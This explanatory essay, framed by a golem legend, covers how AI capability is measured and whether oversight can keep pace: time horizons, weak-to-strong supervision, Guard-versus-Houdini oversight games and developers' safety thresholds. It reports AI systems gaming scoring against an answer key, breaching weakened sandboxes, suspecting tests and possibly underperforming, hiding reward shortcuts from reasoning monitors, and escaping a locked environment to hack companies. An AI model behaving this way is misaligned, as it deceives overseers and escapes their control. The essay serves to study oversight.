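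The two tests are compatible. TasteVal sets the problem and the target score and measures how quickly a researcher reaches it, which current models do very well. Owen and Bye let the model come up with the idea and had to check its account of its own success. They also tested models that were a few months older, and the field moves fast enough that this may explain part of the difference.

Neither result settles whether growth could sustain itself, which would require each gain in capability to speed up research enough to produce the next. Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that AI's effect on research was too weak for this. With the new figures, progress sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues think plausible, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people.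 If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending, it does not sustain itself at all. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations because they assume that results from one chip carry over to research that uses far more chips.

Even a fully automated laboratory would need chips and electricity to grow, and people could refuse to pay for them. But they would have fewer chances to refuse than they do now. At present, a new model requires thousands of human choices about what to try next, and anyone making those choices can notice that something looks wrong. A company could lose those chances gradually, without ever deciding to, by handing over one more task each month because the model does it well, much as the rabbi kept his golem while it grew.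 Anthropic proposes to publish what share of its AI research is done by AI, which would show outsiders how far this has gone.

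## How AI progress is measured: METR's time horizons and Epoch's index

No teller of the Chełm story mentions anyone measuring the golem, though marking its height on the doorpost every Friday would have been enough to warn the rabbi. AI developers and outside groups measure models, usually around the time of each release. Most tests cover one kind of skill, but two measures track progress more broadly. METR's time horizon expresses what a model can do as a length of time, and Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into one score.

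METR's chart is the better known. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's test "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". A model's time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, in hours of human work. It is easy to misread, because a model with a two-hour time horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours and can't do everything a person can do in that time.

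### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Each task has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

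Next, the model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Human reviewers look at suspicious runs, because models sometimes find a way to pass without doing the work. METR then fits a curve to the results. It gives the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

METR chooses the values of *h* and *k* that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. *k* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

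If *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task. Its chance reaches 99 per cent when the task is about 36 seconds long. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, partly because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could make the result unreliable.

METR put GPT-5's 50 per cent time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model's chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who already knew which group their task belonged to would learn little more from the horizon.

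The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who had worked on the same code for years might need much less time.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour.

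Going from 1 hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27), or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months between the two reports. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours. The figures don't have to agree exactly, since models come out some time before METR reports on them and the pace may have changed. The larger problem is that METR measured the 1-hour and 27-hour horizons with different tasks.

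In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228, corrected or removed some old ones, and retested several models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results for both sets, which show how much a change of tasks can matter.

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
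| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

None of these models had changed. At the start of that month, the podcast episode AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes as its example. By the end of the month, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend got steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new task set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

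METR had to keep changing the tasks because models were failing too few of them. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so there were too few failures on long tasks to estimate the horizon precisely.

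Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive, whereas measuring a golem takes no more work as it grows. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts would fail. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she called that much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The 27 hours that her colleagues reported in November is close to her first guess, but it isn't a fair test of the second, which was about software tasks like those in METR's old set. METR had replaced that set because it could no longer be used to measure the best horizon.

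Cotra also doubts that the idea of a time horizon will still make sense for very long tasks. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people would be hopeless, but a month-long project splits fairly well, and a years-long project may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, a team of AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. Still, a steady rise in the time horizon could bring a sudden change in what the models can do this way.

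### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The pace of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

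This is what one would expect if METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were all wrong by the same factor. If every task really takes twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. Likewise, a rabbi whose tape measure was off by a constant factor could find out how quickly his golem doubled in height without knowing how tall it was. But if the error changes with the length of the task, the doubling time could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler mentions one such case that he could not test, in which METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

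Human task time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying the human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a model improved at a steady rate, its time horizon would rise quickly through the first range and then more slowly.

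Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but AI scores can usually show only which of two models is better, and they can't show how much better. That seems right about "capability" in the abstract, and it weakens any picture of AI as something with a height. It weakens METR's narrower finding less, because an hour of a programmer's time is meaningful without a theory of intelligence.

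### Epoch's index

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, and each one is useful only for a while. Strong models all score close to 100 per cent on an easy benchmark and close to zero on a very hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks. A statistical model uses all the scores at once to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. A good result on a hard benchmark then counts for more than the same result on an easy one, and Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

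The zero point and the size of a point are conventions, so a model with 170 points isn't twice as capable as one with 85. Differences are easier to interpret when converted into time. According to Epoch's analysis of September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174, up from the previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain would have taken a little over four months at the earlier pace, and Epoch judged the new score to be above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within about a week.

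One record above the line is weak evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three measures. These were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models most easily because a program can check the answers. Progress hadn't sped up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no outside tools, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier results to compare.

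The public scores also leave out models that a company has built but not released. Outsiders cannot measure these models, just as they could not measure a golem kept inside its maker's house. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), discusses METR's study of Anthropic, which included unreleased models. He grants that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the recent gains to one large step, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are added, though METR's interval for the speed-up is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times.

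### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1 to 100 per cent

Some benchmarks become almost useless within a year. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent.

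By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent, a result that ARC Prize verified and Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In that run, the software around the model was adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard software it scored 70.3 per cent, below the 79 per cent that Mowshowitz reports for Fable 5.2. The adapted software added about 30 points, enough to change which company appeared to be ahead.

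In March the test was too hard to separate weak models from fairly strong ones, since both scored almost nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 100 per cent, at least on the adapted setup, so a better model could not score higher. The test gave useful readings for a few months in between. Developers pay close attention to what well-known benchmarks measure, so some of the rise may reflect practice at this sort of puzzle, but a perfect score on environments that every model failed in March is still a large gain in ability.

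### Strong at one task, weak at the next

In the legend, the golem's height and strength increase together, but a model's abilities are much less even. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that METR added in November to test judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat skilled professionals.

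Epoch found a similar gap between models' scores on its index and their performance on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons that forecasters inferred from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

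The high figures in that comparison were converted from index points, not measured by METR. The 80 per cent standard is also fragile in real work. If more than a fifth of requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing file or an impossible demand, no task is short enough for the model to reach 80 per cent. Still, Naam is right about the direction. METR itself says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that models do worse on messy tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. The charts are a poor guide to how long a job an office can hand to an AI model. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether growth is also slower in office work, which is a more important question.

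METR has also tried measuring what a model adds to a person's work. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is closer to what an employer or a government would want to know, but the study was a pilot with one task, and each new measurement requires new participants.

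The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November report says that capabilities are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". Measurement gets harder because, as models improve, the tasks that still separate them become longer, costlier and harder to score.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a golem's clay, a recent AI model often suspects that it is being measured, and may write so in its reasoning. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than its other recent models. The company says this makes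 the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

For example, the same article reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing, Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic trained the newer model to behave better, but it might also have behaved well because it suspected a test. We can't tell from the 3.1 per cent alone how much each contributed.

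The 96 per cent also needs caution, because considering that something might be a test is weaker than believing it. If a model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, its behaviour in tests would still be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. The results become less representative if the two rates differ, and that difference is harder to measure because a company would have to look for such suspicions in its customers' work.

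A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for tests of capability than for tests of behaviour, since it doesn't help the model solve a problem that is beyond it. But the model can deliberately do worse than it is able to, just as a golem that knew it was being measured could stoop and lead the rabbi to record too low a height. Capability scores are therefore safer as a lower limit on ability than as an upper one, provided that the tester has caught any cheating.

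### Nobody knows the dangerous height

In Arnold's story, the golem becomes dangerous once its forehead is higher than the rabbi can reach. He can check this any morning by putting his hand on its forehead, and lacks only the habit of doing so. Many people check how capable AI systems are, but nobody knows at what level of capability the makers would lose the ability to correct or stop them.

Better measurement doesn't solve this. Suppose that a model would be out of reach beyond a single threshold time horizon, that the best public models are now at 27 hours, and that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The date when a model passes the threshold would then depend on where the threshold is.

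| If the line were at | Models would cross it |
|---|---|
| 8 hours, a working day | about 6 months ago |
| 40 hours, a working week | in about 2 months |
| 170 hours, a working month | in about 10 months |
| 2,000 hours, a working year | in about 22 months |

If the horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, the large systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, each of these dates would shift by a little over four months. The choice of line shifts them by more than two years, so most of the uncertainty would remain even if METR's chart were perfectly accurate.

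If there is a point at which AI systems outgrow human control, METR's time horizon may not be the right scale for locating it. A model with a modest horizon could be dangerous because it is unusually good at breaking into computers, or because somebody runs a hundred thousand copies of it. That point can also move. People may get better at checking AI systems, which would be like the rabbi growing a longer arm, or they may come to depend on the systems so heavily that switching them off would do too much harm.

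One limit in Arnold's story is hard to know in advance, namely how much falling clay a man can survive. The rabbi could safely measure how high he could reach, but he could directly test how much clay he could survive only by letting it fall on him. The ordinary households in Arnold's account managed without knowing this limit, because they followed a crude rule about size that they could apply just by looking at the golem. They presumably lost some weeks of work from golems that would have done no harm.

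## Does oversight keep up? Experiments with weaker supervisors and stronger models

Arnold's rabbi can't reach any higher as the golem grows, but people who check AI systems may be able to improve their oversight. They might train a model to work out what they meant from flawed instructions, have two models argue in front of a judge, or use one AI system to check another. Nobody can yet test these methods on a model that surpasses people at everything, so researchers usually have a weak model stand in for the human and supervise a stronger one, and they vary the gap in capability between the two.

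### A strong student with a weak teacher

Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour partly by having people rate its answers and training it to give more of the kinds they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that nobody could reliably rate a million lines of extremely complicated code. They asked how much a strong model could learn from a supervisor that often gets the answers wrong.

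They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally they trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the perfectly taught copy 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it scores as well as the perfectly taught copy.

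The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest. On 22 language tests, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students recovered only about 10 per cent, and rarely more than 20 per cent even when the two models were close in size.

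The poor result on preferences matters most here because human ratings shape a chatbot through that task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly for superhuman models without further research.

They improved the language results by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confident answers, even where these differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. When the two models were close in ability, it helped less or made the results worse.

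A student can beat its teacher because it already knows much from pre-training, so it needs the labels mainly to learn which task to do. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. But too much training on bad labels undid the benefit. On the preference task, students far stronger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data.

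Even after this kind of success, the weak teacher can't tell which of the student's answers are right, so it has to rely on the student having learned the intended task. The boots trick in Arnold's story has the same weakness, since it works only if the golem cooperates.

Burns and colleagues also named two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, a future model may know human behaviour so well that it most easily learns to predict what a human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may have had no comparable knowledge of how a small model errs. Second, their models' pre-training data already included examples of human-level performance on such tasks, but nobody can supply a superhuman model with examples of superhuman work in the same way.

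### Blind spots

Later work is mostly about which of the teacher's errors the student picks up. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a student inherits only the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. Suppose one rater gets a tenth of the answers wrong at random, while another gets only a twentieth wrong but always misses the same kind of bug. The first rater's mistakes have no pattern for the student to learn, so they may largely cancel out, but the student may learn from the second rater to miss that kind of bug too. This is a concern for human oversight because human experts tend to share blind spots.

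*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work for why a student can outdo its teacher: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training constrains it more, or training stops before it has learned all of the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher must do well on new examples and that its confidence must roughly match its accuracy. A supervisor far too weak for the task therefore can't rely on the student to make up the difference.

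Supervision is harder when people can label only the cases they understand and must hope that the strong model will also handle the cases they don't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested strong models on data unlike their training data and found that they often did worse than their weak supervisors. Their remedy uses several weak supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each one. On unfamiliar data it beat the alternatives by more than 30 per cent, and it gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors without being told which they were. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, learning when to trust a single weak supervisor's labels, and describes the result as "near-lossless".

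### An answer key for the researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

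The agents reached 0.97 with help from the correct answers. Their final method learned from weak labels, but they found it by submitting predictions as often as they liked and having each submission scored against those answers. Without that help, 0.97 would mean that weak supervision is nearly as good as perfect supervision on the kind of task where Burns and colleagues had the least success. Someone supervising a model on work that no human can check has no correct answers to score against, and would have to develop a method on easier problems and hope it transferred.

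The evidence on transfer is mixed. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they drew out the model's knowledge badly and that the method may be sound, but they have not yet shown this.

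The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed and see which version scored higher, which revealed the correct answer. On the programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. So the researchers had trouble supervising the agents that ran their experiment on supervising stronger models. But they understood the methods the agents found, and say that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

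### Guards and Houdinis

The students in these experiments weren't trying to deceive anyone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the stronger model works against its supervisor. They call the supervisor the Guard and its opponent Houdini, after the escape artist, and they measure both with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the Guard's score is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

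*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

When their scores are equal, the Guard wins half the time. Its win rate falls to 24 per cent when Houdini is 200 points ahead, 9 per cent at 400 points and 1 per cent at 800.

Each model has a general score, taken from a public website where people vote on models' answers, and separate scores for its skill as Guard and as Houdini in each game. The researchers expected skill to depend on general ability in three stages. At first, a model is too weak to play, so small improvements make no difference. Then skill rises with ability, and it levels off when there is nothing more to learn. They checked this with a game in which two players count to 21, adding between one and four each turn, and the one who says "21" wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. Once models had found this strategy, further increases in general ability did not improve their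 play.

In a task like the counting game, a modest supervisor could compete with an opponent of any intelligence. The legend has no such ceiling, since the golem keeps growing taller for as long as it lives. It is an open question whether the ability to escape oversight also levels off, and the four games that followed don't settle it.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
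|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret killer among them | Both sides improve, the Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden flaw in a program | Both improve, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps a fictional company's AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

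The gap in the last column is a gap in general ability, and the figures assume the most favourable number of supervisors in a chain. Engels and colleagues estimated the figures from lines fitted to their results, not by counting games won.

Debate scores far higher than the rest, but mostly because of its rules. A judge who flips a coin is right half the time, while a villager or code reviewer who acts at random almost never wins. At this gap, debate's 51.7 per cent is less than two points better than guessing, so debate hardly helps the judge.

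In debate, the trend in judges' performance is more encouraging than its level. More capable judges did better, and the debaters' general ability had little effect on how well judges did. One reason is that each debater has an opponent who gains from its mistakes, which helps counter any extra persuasiveness on one side. This protection would disappear if the two debaters worked together to fool the judge, a possibility the experiment did not cover.

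The figure for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic. In the games the models played, even the strongest attackers didn't clearly win more than half the time against the weakest reviewers, so the 10 per cent presumably applies to stronger attackers than any in the study. More able models won more often because more of their programs worked, not because they were better at disguising flaws. If that is the whole reason, their advantage should stop growing once nearly all of their programs work. But the flaws were simpler than those in real attacks, which can be spread over many files.

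Of the four games, the wargame least resembles the situation it represents. Another model narrated the story and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped, and a model that can write a good escape scene may be unable to escape in practice. In all four games, the models played the villain because they were prompted to, and a model with aims of its own might behave differently. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones exist now. The general lesson that reach depends on the task probably holds despite these limitations, but the percentages may not.

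An unaided person is a Guard whose general score stays the same as new models are released. If Houdini keeps improving, that person will eventually lose, as Arnold's rabbi does. To oversee stronger models, people need help from something that improves along with them.

### Can a weak model stand in for a person?

Debate is one form of help, because a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when someone points it out. But most experiments use weak AI models as judges, which may be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debater the same and changed only the judges, after measuring how much each judge already knew about the subject. If the result in its title holds up, experiments with AI judges underestimate how much debate can help human judges.

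*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about AI judges. It tests whether a weak judge gives better ratings for training a stronger model after a debate than after seeing the answer alone or hearing from a single adviser. Both findings could be true, because a judge may fail to improve on its first opinion and still do better after a debate than after listening to one persuasive adviser. Comparing the methods is more useful to a developer who has to choose one. To learn whether human reach can grow, we need to compare people's judgment before and after a debate, and that evidence is mildly hopeful.

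### A ladder of supervisors

Supervisors can also get help from a chain of models. People check a model slightly more capable than they are, that model checks a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the model they want to supervise. In the legend's terms, the chain is a ladder. Each step is small, but the chain fails if any step fails.

Engels and colleagues worked out when a ladder is worth building. In the simplest case, skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Let *D* be the total gap, *n* the number of steps and *A* the Guard's advantage in skill over a Houdini of the same general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

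*P* = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]^*n*

Adding steps shrinks *D*/*n*, which makes each step safer, but the chance of success for one step is then multiplied by itself more times. The example below uses a total gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success if the Guard has no advantage | Success if the Guard has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% |
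| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% |

If supervising is no easier than evading supervision, a ladder lowers the chance of success, because each step is at best an even contest and the Guards have to win all of them. Suppose instead that a Guard has a 400-point advantage, meaning it would beat an equally able opponent ten times in eleven. Four steps then raise the chance of success from 9 per cent to 33, but eight steps give a lower chance than four.

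A ladder helps when checking is easier than cheating, but it is useless in the games where people would most like to have one. Even where it helps, it may not help enough. Raising the chance of keeping control from one in eleven to one in three is a large improvement, but it still leaves a two-in-three chance of losing control. The success rates for the four games already include the best possible ladder.

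Burns and colleagues had tried something similar with teachers and students. On chess puzzles, they put two models between the weak teacher and the strongest student in size, and each model taught the next. The final student did clearly better than with a single jump. In early trials, the same method helped only a little on the language tests and made no difference on preferences. These results fit the arithmetic fairly well. In chess, students recovered much more of the gap when it was small, so small steps could help. On preferences, they did badly even when the gap was small, and dividing a large gap into smaller ones doesn't help if those are just as hard to close.

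A ladder also has to work again for each new generation of models. If one failure meant losing control for good, a 10 per cent chance of failure per generation would reduce the chance of still being in control to 50 per cent after about six and a half generations, or a little over two years with a new generation every four months. At 1 per cent per generation, it would take about 23 years. The rabbi has only one golem to stop, and a method good enough for him might be far too risky for a company that has to repeat it three times a year.

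### Who checks the supervisor

In all of these experiments, the researchers know what each supervisor is trying to do, which they could not take for granted on a real ladder. The weak teachers made honest mistakes, and the Guards tried to win because they were instructed to. On a real ladder, the model that checks the next one up was itself under suspicion one step earlier. If it had passed by behaving well because it suspected a test, it could approve a successor with the same fault, and the error would carry through to every later step. The formula for the chain treats each step as a separate contest, so it would not account for this.

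One way to check a model's honesty is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. A maker can spoil this check without the model growing, by letting training act on the written reasoning as well as the answers. To estimate the effect, Google looked for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's talk of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where training did not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

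## Many developers at once: safety thresholds and the 2026 proposals to slow down

The households in Arnold's account didn't have to agree on when to stop. Each rubbed out the aleph when its own golem frightened it, losing only a servant, and a household that waited too long endangered only itself.

AI developers differ from the golem's maker on both points. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One developer's system can therefore harm others besides its maker. A developer that stops in time may also lose customers and researchers to rivals, whereas the golem's maker loses only a servant.

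Čapek's robot, "the Golem made flesh by mass production", fits this situation better than the legend's golem. Gelbin also quotes Čapek as saying that people have to keep producing robots because robots "are a war industry". A rabbi can give up his golem without asking anyone, but a factory that stops making robots leaves the market to other factories, and a country that stops making weapons has to think about its enemies.

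### Six developers who all mean to stop

Suppose six developers would each stop in time with probability 0.9, independently of one another. The chance that all six stop in time is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Although each developer is fairly careful, the chance that at least one goes too far is about 0.47. For the chance that all six stop in time to reach 0.9, each would need to stop in time with probability of about 0.983.

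The numbers are invented, and the assumption that the developers act independently is doubtful. They use similar training methods, hire from the same pool and rely on some of the same outside testers. An incident that alarms one will probably alarm the others, and a flaw that one company's tests miss may also escape the others'. If the six always stopped or failed together, there would be a 0.9 chance that all of them stopped and a 0.1 chance that all of them went too far.

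Rivalry, by contrast, lowers the chance that all six developers stop, because once five have stopped, the sixth has the most to gain by carrying on. In the extreme case, where at most one developer ever fails to stop, the chance that all six stop is 1 − 6 × 0.1, or 0.4. So if each developer has a 0.9 chance of stopping, the chance that all six stop can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

Competition may do more damage by lowering each developer's probability of stopping in time below 0.9. If it drops to 0.8 because developers lose more by waiting when others are close behind, the probability that all of them stop in time, assuming they act independently, falls to 0.26.

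Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players would rather both slow down than both race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so a lab would race even if it knew its rivals had stopped. Many people who run the labs say they would slow down if the others did. If they mean it, they are in an easier game, in which they only need a way to know what the others are doing, and inspectors could provide that. In a real prisoner's dilemma, stopping the race would also require penalties. Public statements can't settle which game the labs are in, because a lab that planned to race would say the same thing.

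### From test to safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The developer tests a model, and if the model has reached the threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it has, certain protections must be in place before the developer releases the model or, at the strictest levels, continues training it.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. The matching protections include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), limits on who may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic turned these protections on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because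 it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. The protections were ready, so Anthropic released the model under them without delay.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The tests were also supposed to include a margin, so that they would give warning while a model was still well short of that level. Anthropic set the margin at a factor of six in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. In the golem image, the margin corresponds to an alarm set at the maker's eye level, below the limit of his reach.

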